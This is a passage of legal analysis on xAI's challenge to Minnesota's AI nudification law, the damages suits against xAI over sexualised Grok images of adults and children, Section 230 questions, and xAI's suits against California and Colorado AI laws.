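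### How Grok changed in Minnesota

By then, xAI had already changed how Grok worked in the state, as it had warned it would. In its complaint, which MPR News (2026) quotes, the company predicted that satirical images and restored family photographs would suffer because the law "leaves x.AI no choice." After 1 August, eWeek reports, xAI disabled nudification for Minnesota users and put state-specific restrictions on Grok Imagine. It also told the court that its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than ten percent.

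These changes weakened xAI's request. The state had argued that any financial harm was minor because the company could adjust its tool, and xAI had now done so. With the banned feature switched off, xAI is unlikely to face a penalty of $500,000 for each use unless someone gets around the filters.

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If a law leads a company to block lawful pictures, the blocking is itself a loss of speech. Stras described self-censorship as one of two common kinds of First Amendment injury, though he was discussing who may sue, not who deserves an injunction. If compliance counted against a plaintiff, a company would have to disobey a doubtful law and risk the fines to get an injunction.

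The ten percent figure is of little use in measuring how much lawful speech Minnesotans lost, partly because it could mean either a ten percent increase in blocked requests or an increase of ten percentage points. If Grok used to block 20 of every 1,000 editing requests from the state, the first would bring that to 22 and the second to 120. Some of the newly blocked requests may also have been attempts to undress a classmate in a photo.

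xAI's statement that it disabled nudification in one state is also awkward, because its rules already forbade users everywhere to nudify real people. It told the Eighth Circuit that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News. If those protections worked, xAI should have had little left to disable. Perhaps it was using "nudification" in the law's sense, which includes swimwear and bare chests. In that case the change removed mostly harmless pictures, and xAI has a better argument than its own description suggests.

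### One sentence from the Eighth Circuit

xAI filed a notice of appeal on the day of the ruling. A party that wants an injunction while it appeals ordinarily has to ask the trial judge first, so the company went back to Frank, who refused again. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September that he had stood by his findings on delay and harm. A week later Carmenaty (2026), in *xAI Continuing To Try To Block Minnesota’s New AI “Nudification” Law*, reported that xAI had put the request to the Eighth Circuit. There it disputed the finding that it had sued too late, and Minnesota urged the court to leave the law in force.

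The court granted the injunction on 2 October without explaining why, though it sometimes explains such orders. In January 2026 it suspended an injunction against federal agents and discussed the likely result, the harm to each side and the public interest. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces several paragraphs of that reasoning, along with a partial dissent by Gruender.

Courts weigh roughly those same factors whenever they grant relief during an appeal, so the injunction allows some cautious inferences about the judges' reasoning. They very probably thought that xAI faced irreparable harm, because the lack of such harm would have been an easy reason to refuse. They therefore seem to have disagreed with Frank about the delay, the changes to Grok, or whether lost speech is enough. They probably also thought xAI had a serious First Amendment argument, since an injunction makes little sense for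 a plaintiff who is going to lose. The injunction also changed the status quo, because the law had by then been in force for two months.

The judges who issued the order did not indicate which argument persuaded them. They might have doubted that a state may punish a company for an image it knew nothing about, or that a state may ban images of people who consented. They might have objected only to the law's coverage of the inner thigh. Any of these objections would justify protecting xAI for a few months, but they would lead to very different final rulings, some of which would leave most of the law in force. Different judges may hear the appeal, and an unexplained order on a motion doesn't bind whoever hears it.

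### What the order protects xAI from

The October order may protect only xAI, despite headlines that the court blocked the law. In its July motion, xAI asked for protection only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges should generally give no more relief than the plaintiffs need, and in the case about felons and voting, Stras limited the injunction to the group and its members. A site whose only purpose is nudification would be unwise to rely on the October order.

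Even xAI is not fully protected. The people depicted in Grok's pictures can still sue, and if the state eventually wins, Ellison might seek penalties for August and September, when nothing prevented him from enforcing the law. He might even seek them for pictures that Grok makes while the injunction is in force. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a federal judge has no power to grant immunity from such penalties, Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and the Court left the question open. Penalties can reach half a million dollars for each use, so xAI has some reason to keep its Minnesota restrictions until the case is over.

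### The appeal and the motion to dismiss

The appeal may not settle the First Amendment question either. Formally, the Eighth Circuit has to decide whether Frank abused his discretion. In the voting case, the appeals court reviewed the constitutional argument because the trial judge had ruled on it. In *Kohls*, as in xAI's case, the judge had relied on delay and had not reached that argument. The plaintiffs asked the appeals court for guidance on the merits anyway, and Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide. If the judges take the same view here, a victory for xAI could mean only that Frank must consider the arguments he put off.

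He may have to consider them anyway, because the state's motion to dismiss raises many of the same questions. The state filed it on the day of the August hearing, arguing that xAI lacks standing and, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026), that the law is constitutional. On 26 August both sides asked Frank to put the motion on hold until he ruled on the injunction, and he agreed on 1 September. AI Challenge Watch calls this a stay "pending appeal", but there was nothing yet to appeal. He ruled on the injunction three days later, which removed the reason for the pause, and MPR News (2026) reported then that the motion was still pending.

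An appeal over a preliminary injunction doesn't generally stop the trial judge from proceeding with the rest of the case. If Frank dismissed the suit, the injunction would fall with it and xAI would have to appeal again, on standing or the merits. If he let the suit continue because he found that xAI is allowed to argue on behalf of its users, the company could much more confidently claim their lost pictures as harm. The parties could also agree to wait for the Eighth Circuit. Kohls and Franson did that, and Colloton remarked that their case could probably have moved towards a final decision in the year the appeal took.

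## The lawsuits by people depicted in Grok's images

The Eighth Circuit's order restrains Ellison, but not the people who say Grok undressed them in images. Some of them have been suing xAI since January 2026 under laws much older than Minnesota's. Their cases matter to the free-speech dispute because xAI will eventually have to tell each court who makes Grok's images, and an answer that helps it in one court could hurt it in another.

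### The class action over images of children

Three female plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, filed *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* under pseudonyms on 16 March 2026 in the federal court in San José, California. One of the two defendants is X.AI LLC, the company that later sued Minnesota.

Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user sent Jane Doe 1 sexual images that someone had made from ordinary pictures of her, and a link to a collection showing at least 18 other girls, many of them from her school. Police arrested a suspect later that month. In February the other two plaintiffs learned from investigators that he had made nude images of them too. The complaint alleges that he traded the files online in groups with hundreds of members. No court has yet made findings on these allegations.

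The weak point in the original complaint was xAI's connection to the pictures. The plaintiffs alleged that the man had used Grok through another company's app, which paid for access to Grok and ran on xAI's servers. They called such apps a "cut-out" that let xAI profit while avoiding liability. On 7 July they amended the complaint to add that the app relied on tools from Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and to name that company as a defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The app could have used both companies' models, but if it used only Stability's, xAI played no part in making the three girls' pictures.

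Two plaintiffs who joined in July have a more direct claim, because they say the men used Grok itself. Jane Doe 4, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather turned one photograph of her at about 11 into roughly 7,000 sexual images and videos. He died two days after police charged him, so no criminal trial will test her account. Jane Doe 5, from Wisconsin, alleges that a classmate's adult relative used a picture from her eighth-grade graduation. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office told Judge Frank in July that "five children" were suing over images made with Grok Imagine. That was a simplification, because at least two of the five are now adults and the other company's tools may account for the images of three.

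Her claim also covers what xAI did after it noticed him. In February the company reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law requires. She alleges that the report included only the original, innocent photograph and left out the internet address that would have helped police find him. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that, according to the suit, xAI did not respond when investigators asked for the missing material. Her lawyers say this delayed the investigation for weeks. The national center wrote in March that many companies send it reports with too little information to act on, because the law doesn't require more. xAI's report may therefore have been lawful even without the missing material, though a jury might still think badly of a company that ignored the police.

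The original complaint contains 13 claims. In three, the plaintiffs use Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child pornography crimes sue for damages, to accuse xAI itself of knowingly producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. In a fourth, they accuse it of profiting from sex trafficking. The others, under state law, include negligence, public nuisance, commercial use of a person's likeness and defective design. One of the design claims is for strict liability, so, like the Minnesota law, it doesn't depend on what xAI knew. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that Grok was defective and that the defect injured them, while Minnesota has to prove only that the picture exists and fits the definition.

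To show a defect, the complaint lists precautions it calls standard in the industry, such as removing sexual material from the training data and checking each finished image before the user sees it. It also asserts that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children. If true, this supports Minnesota's ban on the whole capability better than anything in the state's own brief. But it is only an assertion, and a company could answer that filters can at least try to judge age. In a report carried by Michigan Public, NPR found in July that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused a request to put a woman in a bikini. That suggests broad blocking is practical, though not that it would leave lawful users unaffected.

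The plaintiffs first proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose real childhood pictures Grok had turned into recognisable sexualised images, a group they said numbered "at least thousands". Since July they have proposed two nationwide classes, one against each company, with matching subclasses for Tennessee, according to Lieff Cabraser. A judge still has to decide whether the claims have enough in common to be heard as one case. That decision greatly affects how much money is at stake. Masha's Law lets a victim take a fixed $150,000 instead of proving her losses, so 2,000 successful claims would cost $300 million before legal fees.

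Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that it doesn't make safety a top priority is "categorically wrong". xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, did not reply to NPR or CyberScoop. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp* listed no court response from xAI as of April, and later news coverage has not described its defence or any ruling on the merits.

### Other suits over Grok's pictures

A second proposed class action in San José has almost the same name, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, and mainly concerns pictures of adults. A South Carolina woman filed it in January. She had posted a photograph on X of herself fully clothed, and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Three more people have since joined her, including a man from New Jersey and a woman who says her father used Grok to alter pictures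 of her as a child. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists negligence, defective design and defamation among the original claims. To win on defamation, the plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that Grok's post was a false statement by xAI.

So far the two sides have mostly disputed where the case should be heard and whether the plaintiffs can stay anonymous. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 30 July the judge let them stay anonymous. xAI also asked to move the case to northern Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It said that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about the terms. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and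 could not say who had seen which screen. On 28 September the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has not decided whether xAI is liable.

The same kind of clause has worked against Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children. She sued in New York in January, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas for breaching its terms of service. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* describes a filing in which her lawyers call this "jurisdictional bullying". She told Fortune (2026) that the terms are irrelevant to her claim because she is suing over images of her, not her own use of the platform. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a New York judge refused in July to delay moving her case to Texas.

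In a further proposed class action, filed on 26 August, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. She also says that the company feeds the chatbot's abusive pictures back into its training, as Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports. If she can prove this, her case could help Minnesota. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court protected virtual images partly because no child was abused in making them, and that would be harder to say of pictures from a model trained on records of real abuse. xAI also couldn't blame users for the training data, because they don't choose it.

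Two Arkansas families sued on 23 and 29 July, alleging that someone had used Grok to make CSAM of their daughters, who are under 15. Arkansas is in the Eighth Circuit, so any appeal would go to the appeals court that has the Minnesota case. In London, Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament who had criticised Musk, is suing over fake images that showed her as the victim of a planned sexual assault. An English court will not apply the First Amendment or Section 230, on which xAI's main American arguments rest.

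In its July brief, Minnesota told Judge Frank that SpaceX had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in "these and other claims". It cited a WIRED article of 20 May, published before either Asato or the Arkansas families sued, so the reserve may have little to do with those cases. The brief also doesn't show how much of the reserve relates to Grok's images. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company records a loss that it considers probable and can estimate, and doing so is not an admission of liability.

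### xAI's suit against a user

In July, xAI filed its own suit, *X.AI v. Harwood*, in northern Texas, alleging that a South Carolina man broke its terms of service by using Grok to make CSAM. No court has found the allegations to be true. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) discusses the case alongside suits in which other people say that the company is responsible. Techdirt draws the same contrast in its headline, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

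xAI can sue users who make these images and could still be liable to the people depicted, since the law can hold more than one person responsible for a picture. Similarly, a bar may sue a customer who wrecked the place and still owe damages to someone he hurt, if the staff kept serving him when he was plainly drunk. Suing users lets xAI show that it takes its rules seriously and argue in other courts that the wrongdoer is the person who typed the request, but it doesn't show that xAI's filters were good enough.

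The suit also relies on those terms being a binding contract, which another judge has doubted. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled on 13 August that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had given a California user clear enough notice of the terms to form a contract, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The ruling doesn't bind a court in Texas, and the man there may have seen a different page. But if other judges follow Freeman, xAI may be unable to collect damages from users for nudifying people, though it could still close their accounts.

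### Whether Section 230 covers a picture that Grok makes

xAI's most valuable defence in the damages suits, if it can get it, is Section 230. Under that statute, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A service has no such protection for information that it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing.

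The legal site Lawfare distinguishes between X hosting a fake nude that a user made with other software and Grok itself posting on X, because in the second case the platform is putting out its own material. In Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026), law professor Ari Waldman similarly said that the immunity "does not automatically apply" to pictures that people make with the company's own tools. The day after the plaintiffs filed the minors' class action, Miller wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) that the case could test the limits of the immunity statute.

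Federal courts in California will look first to *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that a site helps develop unlawful content, and so loses its immunity, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork.

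A fake nude is much like that message. The class action complaint seems to draw on *Roommates* in alleging that the uploaded photographs "only became unlawful content" once xAI's system had altered them. It adds that the user controls nothing after the prompt, and that the resulting image is "the model's own creation".

xAI could answer that the editor in the example decided to delete the word, whereas Grok changes a picture because a user asks it to. The Ninth Circuit also said in *Roommates* that a site keeps its immunity if it offers a neutral tool that some people use for unlawful ends. This is a respectable argument, but the plaintiffs have a better one. The user supplied a photograph and a request, and neither contained the naked body that made the picture unlawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that Section 230 would not protect content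 that an AI system generates, though a remark from the bench settles nothing.

Some of the claims might avoid the Section 230 question by challenging Grok's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it challenged the product's design, not anything a user had published. But a plaintiff can't avoid Section 230 immunity just by calling something a design claim. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected a design claim that in substance asked a dating app to police what its users said to one another.

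Jane Doe 4 can cite a precedent involving X, then called Twitter. Two boys sued after a sexual video of them stayed on the platform despite their complaints. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their claim that the company had failed to report the video promptly to the national centre after learning of it. Jane Doe 4's claim differs somewhat because xAI did send a report, which she says was useless.

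Section 230 could still block the Masha's Law claims, even though they are based on federal crimes, because courts have generally read its exception for enforcing federal criminal law to cover prosecutions and not private suits. The trafficking claim has its own exception, but under *Does v. Reddit* (2022) the plaintiffs can use it only if xAI itself knowingly took part in trafficking, which would be hard to prove about a company that sold access to a model.

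### How the speech claim and the immunity pull against each other

To claim Section 230 protection in California, xAI would need to tell the court that Jane Doe 4's stepfather made the pictures of her and that Grok only carried out his instructions. Minnesota could then quote that statement to Judge Frank as proof that xAI has nothing of its own to say through Grok. If xAI instead tells Judge Frank that its engineers' choices shape every picture, it strengthens its claim to be a speaker, but the plaintiffs' lawyers in California can quote that as an admission that the company helped create the images.

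The Third Circuit relied on almost the same argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after attempting a dangerous challenge in a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression, as the Supreme Court had indicated in *Moody*, then Section 230 doesn't cover that selection, because it isn't information provided by someone else. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that a site that arranges other people's posts is still acting as their publisher.

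xAI's cleanest way out is to give up the claim to be speaking. A bookseller may challenge a law that would empty his shelves without pretending to have written the books. In the same way, xAI could tell every court that the pictures are its users' speech, claim the immunity in California, and argue in Minnesota for the users' right to make lawful pictures. The price is that its Minnesota case would then depend mainly on whether it may assert rights that belong to its users, which the state disputes.

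xAI could also argue, as the Fourth Circuit has said, that publishers have First Amendment rights in what they choose to carry and that Section 230 exists to protect those choices. That argument works reasonably well for a news feed, but it's less convincing for Grok, which doesn't choose among existing pictures. At most, xAI could claim a right to decide which requests to refuse, and Minnesota is forcing it to refuse more.

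A lawyer might argue both positions. Federal rules let a party plead inconsistent defences. Under the rule described by the Supreme Court in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), courts usually hold a party to an earlier position only if it persuaded a court to accept that position. The Eighth Circuit gave no reasons for its October order, so nobody can tell whether it accepted any theory of who speaks through Grok. xAI could still lose some credibility with judges by contradicting itself.

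A worse outcome for xAI would be to lose on both points. A court could find that xAI helped to create a picture, which is enough to defeat the immunity, but communicated nothing by doing so, which defeats its claim to be a speaker. Both findings can be true because a company can make something without expressing a view, as a chair factory does. Peter Salib's argument that nobody communicates an AI system's sentences would lead to roughly this result.

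Minnesota's position could also hurt the victims' lawsuits. To deny that xAI has speech rights, the state's July brief describes Grok as a tool that a third party "may use to create their own speech". xAI would make nearly the same argument in a Section 230 defense. The brief doesn't bind the women suing in California, who had no part in writing it, but xAI's lawyers may quote the state attorney general against them.

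xAI has mostly treated the images as its users' work. Its Minnesota complaint refers to pictures "that users create", and in *Harwood* it blames the user. In St. Clair's case and the adults' class action, its reported arguments have been about contracts, venue and timing. It has made a speech claim of its own only in Minnesota, where it hasn't raised Section 230. Its positions will conflict directly if it asks a court to dismiss a victim's suit under Section 230 while the Minnesota appeal is pending.

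### What each side does with xAI's figures

xAI put its 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports and 244 arrests in the Minnesota complaint, as Griffith reported, to show its diligence. The attorney general's July brief didn't mention them. By August the state had made them part of its own case, as evidence of how much abuse Grok produces and of how well xAI can identify it.

The plaintiffs in the class action can also use xAI's reports about its users. Masha's Law requires them to prove that xAI acted knowingly, and a company that has reported users 70,000 times can hardly claim that it didn't know what some of them were doing. But this is general knowledge, and xAI will say that the law requires knowledge of the particular image, which nobody at the company sees before Grok delivers it. The reports would help more with a negligence claim, which depends only on what a careful company would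 have foreseen and prevented.

Jane Doe 4's allegations also suggest that the figures are a poor measure of what either side uses them to show. If she is right, xAI sent one report about a man who had made about 7,000 images, so the number of reports could be far below the number of images. Her lawyers say that by early 2026 the national centre had found 90 percent of xAI's reports unusable because they left out information that would identify the user. If that rate held for all 70,000 reports, only 7,000 would have been usable. The 244 arrests may also include her stepfather's, in which case xAI would be counting as a success a case in which, on her account, it delayed the police.

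Plaintiffs in California can also use evidence from the Minnesota case. A plaintiff who says that a product is defective usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. xAI told Judge Frank that it could switch off nudification selectively, and after 1 August it did so for one state. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make their products safer. But they can use it to show that the measure was feasible if the company disputes that, so xAI would probably do better not to dispute it.

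### What a win in Minnesota would leave standing

The damages suits will go on even if the courts strike down the Minnesota law. They rely on federal statutes and on ordinary state negligence and product liability law, none of which Judge Frank has been asked to consider. The victims are not parties to the Minnesota case, so a judgment there can't bind them. If xAI loses, however, it could be bound by findings against it. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a court may hold a defendant to a finding it contested and lost in an earlier case, even when the new plaintiff took no part in that case.

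Many of xAI's arguments against the Minnesota law would also help it little against these plaintiffs. Its overbreadth claim uses the man in the Speedo and the woman who wanted a nude picture of herself as examples of other people's lawful pictures. Jane Doe 5, by contrast, is suing over sexual images of a 14-year-old that an adult allegedly passed to other men. In *United States v. Anderson*, the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a conviction over an altered image of a child and still upheld it.

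One kind of victory for xAI in the Minnesota case would also affect these lawsuits. If the Eighth Circuit held that a state may not penalise the maker of an image generator without proof of knowledge or recklessness, the same reasoning would apply to damages, because the First Amendment limits private suits over speech as well as public penalties. The ruling would bind the judges hearing the Arkansas families' cases. Any claim based on strict liability could then fail, but a claim that xAI knew what it was doing would survive. Courts in California could consider the ruling but would not have to follow it.

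A ruling from California could affect the dispute in Minnesota. Minnesota's nudification law left Section 230 unchanged, so if the Ninth Circuit decided that the immunity covers pictures Grok makes on request, xAI would have a second argument against Minnesota's penalties, though it would first have to amend its complaint to include it.

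## xAI's challenges to other state AI laws

Before suing Minnesota, xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data and Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. Both suits are mainly about what a state requires a developer to say. Little of their argument applies to the Minnesota suit, which is about what a state stops Grok's users from making.

### The case that X won in California

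xAI took its argument against California from a suit that X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought before xAI bought it in 2025. A California law called AB 587 required large social media companies to send the state reports on how they moderated posts, including how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge saw this as routine business disclosure and let the law stand. In the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court for California and its neighbours reversed him.

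Courts usually apply a lenient standard to laws that require a company to publish facts about its products, because the First Amendment gives less protection to commercial speech, a category centered on advertising. The Ninth Circuit held that X's reports fell outside that category. A company that must say whether it considers a post about campus protests hate speech is giving its opinion on a disputed subject. In an extract printed by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges called such opinions "sensitive, constitutionally protected speech" and said that a state could compel them only if the law passed strict scrutiny. California settled the following year and agreed not to enforce the reporting rules at issue.

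### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to build it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. The next day, it posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

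Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March. He first cited a Ninth Circuit rule that favoured xAI, under which a law that makes a company speak directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. But he concluded that these summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between competing models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to change Grok's answers by exposing "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that this phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his example, which he said was not political, of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it.

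AB 587 required X to disclose its opinions, while AB 2013 requires xAI to disclose facts about the data it used to train its models. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, suggest that courts may be implicitly making roughly this distinction, and they advise legislators to ask companies for facts, not judgments.

Bernal still had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allows a state to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome. He chose a stricter test, a form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mainly against misleading advertisements. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under the stricter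 test, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demands more than it needs, but that possibility was not enough for an injunction.

xAI's most serious objection is that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Bernal had relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision upholding an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company urged the Supreme Court to review that decision. Shoppers would also like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, it wrote, and if usefulness to a buyer makes speech commercial, a state could demand almost anything. It claimed a "right to remain silent" about its data, and argued that the easier tests were meant for companies that had already chosen to advertise. Intermediate scrutiny does supply some limit.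 Whether it is firm enough is a fair question, and a judge on xAI's appeal has asked it.

At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest of the Ninth Circuit asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the proceedings before him, and the disclosure duty remains in force. California argues that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state has unexpected support from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief, which argues for a relaxed test and says xAI has shown no violation.

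Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI in the appeal could endanger two other disclosure laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks. Such a ruling would help xAI much less in Minnesota, because the nudification law doesn't require the company to publish anything.

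xAI's reliance on hypotheticals has hurt it in both states. In California, Bernal rejected the trade-secret claim for now because the complaint offered hypotheticals without alleging that xAI's datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its methods of cleaning them were distinctive. Minnesota makes much the same criticism of xAI's examples of lawful pictures. Timing hurt xAI less in California. It sued three days before AB 2013 took effect and 15 months after the governor signed it, but Bernal still considered its constitutional claims. In Minnesota, Judge Frank counted a wait of under three months against xAI and did not reach its constitutional claims.

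### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, loan, home or medical care. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or effect that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The law exempted differences meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000.

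xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, argued that the company would have to retrain Grok to give answers that matched Colorado's opinions on race. Its main authority was *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. xAI added that the law regulated business far outside the state, was too vague, and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It has raised none of those additional claims against Minnesota.

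*303 Creative* may help xAI less than the complaint suggests. Both sides in that case agreed that the designer's websites would be her own expression, and Colorado has made no such concession about Grok. Colorado's AI law also applied only where an AI system's output was used in a decision about a person. If a bank has Grok rank mortgage applicants, the ranking is a step in lending money, and a state may forbid discrimination in lending even though lenders use words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer who has to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". xAI has a stronger argument about the exemption. A state that forbids unequal treatment for one purpose and allows it for another appears to be taking sides, but that is a First Amendment problem only if the output is speech.

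No court has ruled on these claims. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on xAI's side, arguing that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to correct for unintended disparities while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion the same day. xAI and Colorado then agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April.

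The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state from even opening an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company must file within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The pause also covers any law passed in the same legislative session to replace SB 24-205. It therefore covers SB 26-189, which replaced the repealed SB 24-205 on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) gave 26 October as the date of the hearing on its rules. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November, shows no motion for an injunction.

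xAI therefore got from Colorado by agreement what Minnesota would not give it in July. The terms are also better than those it later won from the Eighth Circuit. Colorado may not penalise it for anything that happens during the pause, whereas Ellison might still seek penalties for pictures that Grok made while the October injunction was in force. The price is that xAI has no ruling, and much of its complaint attacks a statute that no longer exists.

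### X's suit over election deepfakes

X Corp. had already sued Ellison in the same federal court in April 2025, a month after xAI bought X. That suit challenges Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, which makes it a crime to share a realistic fake of someone without their consent, close to an election, to hurt a candidate or influence the result. X argued that fear of prosecution would lead platforms to remove lawful political posts, that the law was too vague, and that Section 230 barred Minnesota from punishing a platform for what its users post. The Eighth Circuit did not address those arguments in *Kohls*, a case about the same law, which it decided on standing and delay.

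The Section 230 argument had more success in California. In August 2025 a federal judge sided with X and other challengers, ruling that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230's immunity. The law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election fakes. In the appeal, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, argues that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 and that the law is a content-based restriction on speech.

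Of these laws, the election law most resembles the nudification law, since it also restricts fake pictures of real people and doesn't require anyone to publish anything. xAI probably left Section 230 out of the nudification suit because Grok makes the pictures itself, whereas X carries videos that other people made. It is harder to explain why xAI left out vagueness, which it has argued against California and Colorado, even though it is unclear whether a man's chest is a "breast" or how much skill counts as "technical skill". xAI may have worried that a vagueness claim would lead the court to ask Minnesota's judges what the law means, and that they might read it narrowly enough to save it.

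### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, less than three weeks before xAI sued California, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the department's intervention in Colorado as consistent with that order. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the intervention was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

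The order cites Colorado's law as an example of flawed state regulation. It also calls on the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, or that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The first description is roughly xAI's account of SB 24-205, and the second is its account of AB 2013. The nudification law matches neither, because it compels no disclosure and a realistic fake nude is not a truthful output. It fits the order only as another state rule that a national company has to follow.

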